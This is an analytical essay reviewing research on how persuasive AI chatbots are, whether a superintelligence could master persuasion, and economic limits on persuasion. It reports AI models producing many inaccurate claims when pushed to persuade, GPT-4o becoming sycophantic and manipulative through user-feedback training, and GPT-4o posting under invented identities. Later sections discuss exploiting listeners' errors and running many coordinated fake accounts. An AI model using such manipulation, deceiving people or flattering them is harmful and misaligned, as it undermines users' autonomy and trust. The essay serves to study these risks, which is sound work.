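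Persuasiveness also depended on the instructions given to the model. The British researchers compared eight instructions, several taken from theories of persuasion. One called for reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and another for deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to provide facts and evidence did best, with a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

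Personal data made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender and political leanings. Each method of using this information added less than one point. These results don't show how much a persuader could do with far deeper knowledge of someone.

The advantage of conversation is less certain than it looks in the table. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The British experiment was one of the largest on the subject and found an advantage for conversation with two models, so its result is probably more reliable.

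### Facts, true and false

The most persuasive versions of the chatbots made more checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude shift. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested. When a larger model, a reward model or a different instruction made a chatbot more persuasive, it usually also made the chatbot give more information.

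Many of these claims were false. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of them, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The update that made GPT-4o much more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

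The evidence mostly suggests that lying is not what persuaded people. A model told to make up information produced more false claims than one told to use real information, but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem more like a by-product of saying as much as possible, though they may be hard to avoid for anyone who wants the strongest effect. A chatbot that combined the best model, instructions and training would shift attitudes by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

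Facts also mattered in real election campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That shift is small, but larger than a video advertisement usually achieves. On a less partisan question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a chatbot arguing in favour raised support among sceptics by nearly fifteen points.

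PsyPost reports that the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding that purpose. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that these chatbots' facts, too, were sometimes wrong, especially when they argued for right-wing positions.

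All of these experiments measured persuasion in general. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier experiments of this kind didn't track how often models used manipulative tactics, so a large attitude shift could come from good reasons, bad ones or both.

### Does the cleverest model win?

Models improved very quickly in 2025, which allowed a more direct test. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Its figures are percentages of people who supported the chatbot's side after talking with it, not points on a scale of agreement.

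In August 2025, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for a real campaign video. The videos lasted at most a minute and nobody could argue back with them, so the chatbots had more time as well as more flexibility. In November the researchers tested four of the leading models of the day:

| Model | Increase in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
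| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The more intelligent models in this ranking weren't always more persuasive. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, which was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier, but it was the least persuasive of the four. The companies ranked in much the same order in both experiments, which suggests that something in how each company trains its models has a lasting effect on how persuasive they are.

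Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Their data offer some support. Grok 4 was used in both experiments, while the other three companies had released newer models in between, so Grok can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from about 3 percentage points to 6, and OpenAI's model went from 1 point behind Grok to nearly 4 ahead. But the two experiments used different people and partly different arguments, and changes of this size could easily be partly due to chance.

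The American results also suggest that giving people many facts is a good way to persuade them, but not always the best one. The instruction that had worked best in Britain made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more cited evidence were no more persuasive than others. In the most persuasive conversations, the chatbot tended to suggest something concrete to do after the chat, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it had no special instructions. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action because someone is already being persuaded.

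### AI against expert humans

Until recently, experiments mostly found AI models and people about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several studies used versions of GPT-3. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes most of the variation to the model, the topic and whether there was a live conversation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis had only twelve results to compare, too few to show that any one of these factors mattered.

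Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave humans a much better chance to win. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The researchers didn't tell these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

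The first experiment compared AI models with three groups of human persuaders on British policy questions: a random group of online workers, people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third of the four experiments brought in professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

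| Human persuaders | Their shift, in points | AI's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans. Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models. Among people who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

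The second experiment tested ways to close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could be chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI models in the same experiment.

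In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is probably the most informative result in the literature on whether intelligence makes models more persuasive. Slowing the models down left their intelligence unchanged but reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. It also cut the number of checkable claims they made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

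The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Even after coaching, the debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as a slowed-down AI that made twelve. Perhaps they chose better claims or had other persuasive skills. The slowed-down AI also kept people talking for longer, 6.4 turns against 4.7, so the contest wasn't quite equal. The chat rules may also have handicapped the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner can.

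In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from the same firm, which had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, to persuade people to donate to the charity from a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI was three times as effective, but the difference was only 15 pence a person. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and most of the AI's advantage came from donors giving more.

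Linch says the paper substantially overstates this result, because donations of a fraction of a pound may not predict decisions about large sums. This criticism is fair, since people had received the bonus for taking part and lost almost nothing by giving it away. The experiment does show that AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say, but it is very weak evidence about whether an AI could get someone to hand over their savings or break a rule at work.

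### How long do the effects last?

An influential 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suggests that attitude shifts from a conversation with an AI can last. As Linch recounts, talking with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The study didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, but earlier attempts to change such beliefs had done much worse.

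The effects of AI persuasion on political opinions seem to fade. In the British experiment with 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect in the election study remained after more than a month, according to a summary of Lin and colleagues. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their contests with experts, most of which had taken place about ten months earlier. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also offered participants a new £1 bonus to test for an effect on donations, and detected none.

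The difference may arise because a conspiracy theory makes factual claims that someone can permanently refute, whereas people keep hearing both sides of an argument about taxes or immigration. If so, a persuader who wanted a lasting change in political opinion would have to keep repeating the effort. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Fading matters much less to a persuader who needs only one action, such as making a payment or revealing a password.

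### From chatbots to a superintelligence

Intelligence clearly helped models persuade people in these experiments. A model has to understand the position it is defending and respond sensibly to what the other person says, which the smallest models couldn't do. Even at human speed, leading models did as well as coached elite debaters and about twice as well as ordinary online workers. Knowledge explains part of this, since a model can recall statistics on almost any policy without looking them up, but picking the relevant ones takes skill.

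But above a basic level of competence, other factors mattered at least as much as capability. The models' lead over the best humans came from writing faster and at greater length, which doesn't require greater intelligence. In the British experiment, one round of ordinary post-training increased persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to. These findings count against the idea that persuasive skill simply follows from general intelligence. They don't refute the mastery argument, because a superintelligence could write as fast as it needed to and might train itself.

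How fast people can read limits how much an AI can gain by making more claims. The AI models gained 4.2 points by making 37 claims instead of 12. Even if tripling the number again, to about 110, brought the same gain, a 14-minute conversation would then contain a new claim every eight seconds, more than most people could read, let alone weigh up. A superintelligence would therefore have to gain most of its further advantage in some other way, such as by choosing better claims.

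If the trend continues and each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, a million times as much computing power would add about 9.5. That would make a model a much better campaigner, but nowhere near able to make anyone believe anything. The true figure could easily be lower, because the relationship may flatten, as the single-message study suggests, and because someone who already agrees at 80 out of 100 has only 20 points left to move.

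It could also be much higher. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, and a superintelligence might differ from today's models in ways that more computing power alone wouldn't produce. The models in these experiments had one short conversation with each stranger and mostly followed strategies that human researchers had picked. Ethical rules also keep experimenters from testing a persuader that lies without restraint. Linch illustrates how much this might matter with two results for GPT-4o. OpenAI had contractors rate its arguments in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on the forum itself, where it invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, it reached about the 98th.

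Experiments also lag behind model releases. The contests with human experts ended on 13 May 2026, so they include no model released after that. Linch considers it surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive the latest systems are.

The single-message study gives a reason to be cautious about extending any trend. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 for coherence and staying on topic had no persuasive effect, but above about 2.5 the effect rose steeply. A researcher who could test only the weakest models would have had no way to predict that rise. There might be another threshold above the level of today's models, for instance when a system can plan a relationship with someone over several months, and a 15-minute experiment couldn't detect it.

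## Could an AI master persuasion without practising on people?

One argument against superpersuasion is that persuading people is a skill like selling cars, which takes practice, and a superintelligence would have nobody to practise on. Language models learn about people mostly by reading. Reading can teach a model to predict what someone will say, and what they probably believe and want. But to persuade someone, the model needs to know how what they do would change depending on what it said. A model might read that people who get handwritten letters from a charity give more money. The letters may persuade people to give more, or charities may write by hand only to their most generous donors.

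According to this argument, today's models get almost no practice at intervening in social situations. Developers train them on which answers people prefer, but those preferences don't show which answers changed anyone's mind. To create a master persuader, a developer would have to hire enormous numbers of people or find a cheap stand-in for them, such as other AI systems. If people cost too much and the stand-ins are too unlike them, this feedback bottleneck could leave even very advanced AI socially clumsy.

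An AI can practise mathematics and programming, as it can Go, without involving people. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and tests show whether a program does its job, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from every attempt.

### How many people does one lesson take?

Feedback from people is also noisy. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two messages is more persuasive, shows each to a different group, and asks everyone to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. People vary so much that the average of a small group can be badly off. A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for each message:

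n ≈ 16σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary, and d is the difference between the messages that the developer wants to be able to detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the numbers are:

| Difference to detect, in points | People per message |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 400 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the messages are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. The formula assumes that the developer randomly assigns people to two equal-sized groups, the people don't influence each other, answers vary equally in both groups, and the developer planned only this comparison. A developer who tests a hundred messages and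 picks the winner needs more people, because a few messages will do well by luck.

When planning their experiment, Dalmiere and colleagues used a different type of test and calculated that they needed about 146 people in each of five groups to detect a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, which would be about 8 points on the scale above. The 76,977 participants in the British experiment with 19 models would be enough for fewer than four comparisons that could detect a one-point difference.

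The arithmetic may also explain why coaching did so little for the elite debaters who lost to AI. Each debater got feedback on only about 20 conversations. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 20 conversations has a standard error of 5.6 points, which is more than the likely difference between two decent tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the debaters did learn to imitate the AI a little, making 54% more checkable claims after coaching. Even a canvasser who had 10,000 conversations over a career, using one opening in half of them and another in the rest, could detect a difference no smaller than about 1.4 points, and only if someone had measured every listener's opinion.

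But the formula gives the sample size for one nearly certain comparison, not for learning to persuade. Asking people's opinions beforehand removes much of the noise. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 falls to 3,600. A learner can also learn about tone, length and choice of evidence from the same conversation, and it can start slightly favouring a tactic long before it's sure that the tactic works. Human canvassers each learn mostly from their own conversations, whereas a developer can train one model on the conversations of every copy.

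Finding enough people is a serious obstacle for a university, but not for a company with a popular chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Two groups of 10,000 would together have been one user in 25,000.

### Practising on simulated people

The cheapest substitute for a person is a language model that plays one. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such a training environment in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. A simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of being pushed, or mixed feelings. A small model with 4 billion parameters tries to persuade it about a topic such as medical treatment or money.

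The method overcomes the shortage of feedback in a way that would be impossible with people. After every reply, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. It records the probabilities the listener's model gives to "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy. The software subtracts the probability of "no" from that of "yes" and averages the result across the three questions. The persuader's reward is half the rise in this average, so a rise from −0.4 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.3. The persuader therefore learns which message helped, as well as whether the whole conversation succeeded.

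After training, the small model got full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model without this training. Without being told how to structure a conversation, the trained model learned to open with questions about the listener's worries, which it did about 80% of the time, and to offer concrete plans later. With two listeners it hadn't encountered in training, it got full agreement 75% and 45% of the time. All of these listeners were language models, though, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the skill would work on people.

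There are good reasons to doubt that practising on simulated people would work nearly as well as practising on real ones. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took real posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They paired replies that had succeeded with replies to the same post that hadn't, then asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply. The models' agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they gave the wrong answer 41% to 46% of the time. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas the human posters were more often persuaded by new ideas.

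Some of that disagreement may come from the people. A poster might never have read a good reply, or might have been in a stubborn mood, and another human judge might not have done much better than the models. But the models also agreed with one another far more than with the humans. Persuading several simulated listeners is therefore weak evidence that an AI could persuade people, because the simulated listeners may share quirks. The same caution applies to *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which reports that small models trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading two others.

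Simulated listeners can also reward bad persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested a "persuader" that only repeated that the claim was true or false. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved a simulated listener's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's real arguments left it at 3%. Among six persuaders, the repeater ranked second with one kind of ordinary simulated listener and first with another, ahead of most or all of the leading models. A system trained on such listeners might learn to repeat itself.

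The same researchers built a better listener that keeps track of several connected beliefs and updates them according to the rules of probability. The repeater came last against this listener. An AI judge rated the listener's behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants, but its advantage over ordinary simulations in predicting real people's final opinions was too small to be decisive. The researchers leave the question of whether a persuader trained on simulations can persuade humans to future work.

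The closest thing to a direct test measured helpfulness, not persuasion. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an assistant on different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy that practised on a role-playing language model beat the original assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The one that practised on a simulator trained on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

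On a separate benchmark, using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but enlarging the simulator trained on real messages did. This suggests that a more capable model doesn't automatically imitate people more realistically, and that records of real behaviour supply something it lacks. The choice between the two kinds of practice made little difference in maths and coding, where there is usually a right answer. It made the most difference in creative writing, which, like persuasion, depends more on what the user wants.

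Simulated people are also too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service AIs succeeded with 63.6% of real customers but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. The simulated customers were more polite, volunteered all the relevant information and put up with mistakes. A persuader that had practised only on simulated customers like these would be poorly prepared for someone who is busy, annoyed and suspicious.

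### Learning from real conversations

A developer can also collect real people's reactions once and reuse them, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the reward model in their British experiment. The reward model made AI more persuasive to new participants, which simulated practice hasn't yet been shown to do, although commercial models gained little from it.

That small gain could mean that strong models have little left to learn from feedback, but the method was also very limited. The reward model could only choose among replies that a chatbot had already written, so it couldn't discover a strategy that none of them contained. The researchers also suspect that commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Developers could instead train the chatbot itself to maximise the predicted change, but it might then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and need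 fresh conversations with people to correct them.

Companies with popular chatbots have far more conversations than any experiment. In some, a user states a belief at the start and says at the end that the chatbot changed their mind. A company could search its logs for these conversations and train a model on them. But people who stay until the end of an argument differ from those who leave, some say "you're right" just to end it, and the logs don't show what anyone would have believed without talking to the chatbot.

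The company can solve part of this problem by giving different versions of the chatbot to random groups of users and comparing what they do. This is a real experiment, but it only works if the company can observe the result. Purchases and renewed subscriptions appear in its records immediately, but votes don't, and the company can detect a lasting change of opinion only if someone asks users again months later. Practising on users would therefore probably make an AI better at selling things before it became better at changing political beliefs.

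### When ChatGPT learned to flatter

A company can unintentionally train a model to influence people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

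Part of the cause was that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to the signals it used to reward the model in training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time, according to the text reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

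Tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users who tried it rated it well, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that these ratings persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The test was distorted by the same preference for pleasing replies that had distorted the training.

This is good evidence that a model can learn manipulative behaviour from ordinary user feedback, without anyone asking for it or any great advance in intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that the model became good at changing minds. Thumbs-up ratings reward a model for agreeing with people, which is almost the opposite of changing their minds. What a model learns depends on which reaction its developer rewards. If OpenAI had rewarded purchases instead of approval, the model might have learned to persuade people to buy things.

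### Trial and error without advanced AI

In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a LessWrong writer called trevor makes a much stronger claim about feedback, arguing that social media companies could have built powerful manipulation tools with the technology of ten years earlier. They can show different combinations of posts to millions of people, record how each person reacts, and use software called a multi-armed bandit to gradually favour the combinations that work. A company doing this wouldn't need to understand why a technique works, or have a psychologist who could think of it.

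His main example is the "clown attack", discrediting an idea by making sure that people mostly encounter it through others they look down on. He is more than 70% confident that this is common and that governments or intelligence agencies do it deliberately. He also thinks platforms could learn from tiny signals, such as how fast someone scrolls past a post.

trevor gives very little evidence that anyone has done this. He concedes that he can't know what techniques such software would find, because only the largest technology companies and some intelligence agencies have enough data to run it. He points to ideas that became embarrassing to hold, such as the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, but ideas can acquire unpopular supporters without anyone arranging it. He also says that the burden of proof should fall on people who think our minds are safe, which doesn't make up for the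 missing evidence.

The mechanism is plausible, and the sample-size formula supports part of his case. A platform that could experiment on 100 million people could make 5,000 separate comparisons, each precise to one point. But it would be measuring clicks and viewing time, and a post that keeps someone scrolling may not change their opinions. His argument is therefore more convincing about habits that a platform can record than about beliefs, which it can't record. If he is right about beliefs too, a limit on general intelligence would not remove the danger.

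### Could reasoning replace practice?

Two replies to the feedback argument don't depend on finding a stand-in for people. The first is that general reasoning carries over to social skill. Text can teach more than prediction, because some of it describes what happened when people intervened. Psychologists publish experiments, salespeople write memoirs, and users of the forum ChangeMyView mark which replies changed their minds. A system that understood all of this could work out a lot about persuasion before it spoke to anyone.

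The contests with human experts support this reply. Professional canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who had far less practice, at about 13 practice conversations each. AI models beat both groups. The canvassers were used to speaking aloud and asking for donations, so much of their experience may not have helped them type about government policy. Still, it's hard to argue that practice on people is essential when AI models won so clearly without a career's worth of it.

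But the AI models had benefited from other people's practice. Hackenburg and colleagues told them to rely on information because the earlier British experiment had found that this worked best. In the donation experiment, they again used an approach that previous research had found effective. This shows that feedback from real people is still valuable, but also that once it exists, someone can pass it on in a short instruction. A superintelligence wouldn't have to repeat experiments that it could read about.

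A model may also persuade people without understanding them very well. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that language models did worse than human persuaders against an automated target when the models had to find out for themselves what the target knew and wanted. It concluded overall that models can persuade without planning around the other person's state of mind. Supplying a lot of relevant facts is one way to do that.

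The other reply is that a system could learn about its listener during the conversation. If a clerk mentions that she is afraid of her manager, the system wouldn't need to have practised on 10,000 people to find that out. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* notes that a chatbot could adjust its tone and arguments to what someone says, which people find hard to do on the spot. Useful signals may also appear early. When Moore and colleagues asked participants for their opinion after every message, about half hardly moved, while most of the others shifted a lot near the start and then drifted partly back.

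So far, though, there is little sign that adapting to the listener makes persuasion much more effective. In the British experiment, telling models about a participant's opinions and background added less than half a point. In the contests with experts, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. These were short conversations between strangers about policy, where there may not have been much to adapt to. Someone deciding whether to break a rule at work has fears and loyalties that matter more to the decision, and an AI that noticed them might be much more persuasive.

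A more intelligent system would probably need less practice for each thing it learned, and could build better simulations from the same records. But it couldn't be sure its simulations of people were accurate without checking them against real people. How much this limited it would depend on its access. With the logs of a popular chatbot and permission to experiment on its users, it would have more practice than any human persuader in history. On an isolated computer, it would have only what it had read, its own simulations, and the reactions of its few operators.

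## Is there a limit to how far words can move a person?

A superintelligence could never beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because a player who makes no mistakes never loses. The game has a low skill ceiling, meaning extra ability soon stops helping. If persuasion also has a low ceiling, the mastery argument fails even for a system that can learn anything, because there would be little left to learn.

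### Does persuasion have a skill ceiling?

The ceiling on skill is fairly high in medicine and law, since most people couldn't become good doctors or lawyers. It is very high in chess and mathematics, where a tiny group of people outclasses everyone else. Sceptics about superpersuasion argue that ceilings this high are rare and mostly exist where the rules are exact, success is easy to measure and luck matters little. Persuasion has none of these features. Circumstances change, chance plays a large part, and people resist when they notice that someone is trying to influence them.

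The sceptics also doubt that extraordinary persuaders exist among humans. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, so they may just have suited the moment. Hypnosis mostly works on people who want it to work. Once salespeople reach a fairly low level of skill, they seem to succeed mainly by finding the right customers and trying many times.

Defenders of superpersuasion reply that some people are clearly exceptional persuaders. Even the sceptic who made the skill-ceiling argument agreed that US President Lyndon Johnson had extraordinary political talent. But Johnson could also offer senators favours, which is closer to trade than to persuasion. Defenders also argue that success in almost every field rises with general intelligence, even among the most intelligent people. The sceptic answered that the correlation isn't very strong and differs between fields.

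Another reply is that people's preferences are not fully consistent. Someone may believe both that she should never lend money to strangers and that she should never abandon a person in trouble. If a stranger in trouble asks her for a loan, her answer may depend on which principle comes to mind first, and a persuader can influence that without changing either principle. Defenders add that an AI could find such conflicts by reading what each of us has written online. It could also talk privately with each voter, whereas a politician has to give everyone the same speech.

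The skill-ceiling argument is right that luck limits how often any single attempt succeeds, but skill still matters over many attempts. A good poker player loses many hands and still wins over a year. In the contests with human experts, the AI models did better than even the best human persuader, so the best humans are below the ceiling, at least in short typed conversations about policy. The contests don't show how far above the AI models the ceiling is.

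### The best a prosecutor can do

Economists have calculated an exact limit on how far words can move a listener who reasons perfectly about evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the results honestly.

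Suppose there are 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor presents no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs tests that always reveal the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. He gets the most convictions with a less accurate investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are guilty, which just meets her standard for conviction. She therefore convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

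No prosecutor, however clever, can get more than 60. When someone reasons correctly, evidence that could raise her belief must also be able to lower it, and her average belief over all the possible results has to equal the belief she started with. If q is the share of defendants she convicts, and she is at least 50% sure each time, then:

0.5 × q ≤ 0.3, so q ≤ 0.6

In general, the chance of persuading a listener to act can't exceed her starting belief divided by the belief she needs before she will act. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor couldn't do better under any other rules of communication, including rules that let him lie, as long as the judge takes those rules into account.

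A demanding listener is therefore very hard to exploit. Suppose that only 100 of every 10,000 requests to change suppliers' bank details are genuine, and that the accounts clerk who handles them approves a request only when she is at least 95% sure it is genuine. If she judges the evidence correctly, she can approve at most one fake for every 19 genuine requests, so no more than 5 of the 9,900 fakes can succeed, however intelligent the fraudster is.

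The ceiling is much less reassuring for people who are already nearly convinced. A judge who starts out 45% sure of guilt and needs to be 50% sure could end up convicting 90% of the time. The ceiling also applies only to information. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) distinguishes providing information from changing people's incentives and from making an action easier for them. A prosecutor who bribes the judge is changing the judge's incentives, so the ceiling doesn't apply.

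### When the listener makes mistakes

The 60% limit depends on several assumptions about the judge:

- Her starting belief is accurate.
- She changes her mind by the right amount when she sees evidence.
- She knows how the prosecutor produces the evidence, including whether several pieces of it come from the same source.
- She works out for herself what the evidence means.

Real people often fail to meet these conditions, and a clever persuader can exploit many of their mistakes. Suppose the clerk thinks that 20% of requests are genuine, when only 1% are. By the same calculation, about 130 of the 9,900 fakes could then succeed, instead of 5. She could easily make this mistake if AI made fakes much more common before she noticed.

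A listener who misjudges the strength of evidence can be easier or harder to persuade. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) returns to the prosecutor and gives him a judge who over- or under-reacts to evidence. Its formula implies that he can get convictions in 69% of cases if her belief moves one and a half times as far as it should, and in 43% if it moves only half as far. Presenting the evidence in two stages helps him with the judge who overreacts but harms him with the one who underreacts. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) points out that a persuader does worst with a stubborn listener who never changes her mind and best with a gullible one who believes whatever he suggests. Being irrational doesn't always make someone easier to manipulate, but a smarter persuader could work out which mistakes a listener makes and adapt to them.

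Not knowing where evidence comes from is more dangerous. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a listener who wrongly assumes her sources are independent. She starts by thinking two possibilities are equally likely, and chooses one once she is two-thirds sure of it. The persuader wants her to choose the wrong one. With a single source whose accuracy she knows, he can fool her only a third of the time.

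With ten sources that are each right 60% of the time, he can fool her two-thirds of the time. In a third of cases, he has all ten tell the truth. In the rest, he has six lie and four tell the truth. Each source is still right 60% of the time, so she would find nothing wrong if she checked its record. But she treats a six-to-four majority as good evidence, and that majority is always wrong. As the number of sources grows, his chance of fooling her approaches 100%. If she understood the arrangement, she would never be fooled, because she could believe the sources when they all agreed and believe the minority when they split.

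This matters for AI because one system could run thousands of accounts that seem to belong to different people. But Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. It requires a listener who never suspects coordination and a persuader who controls all of the listener's sources.

A persuader can also change how people interpret evidence without changing the evidence. In *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024), a politician tells voters before an election that the voting system might be fair or might be rigged against him. A voter who expects him to win accepts the first story if he wins and the second if he loses. Either result makes her more confident that he is the rightful winner, which could never happen if she reasoned correctly. Aina shows that when there are only two possibilities and someone starts out thinking them equally likely, the right set of stories can lead her to any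 belief about them, whatever she then observes. But Aina assumes that the listener considers only the stories she hears, accepts whichever best fits what she observes, and never asks why the politician told her two.

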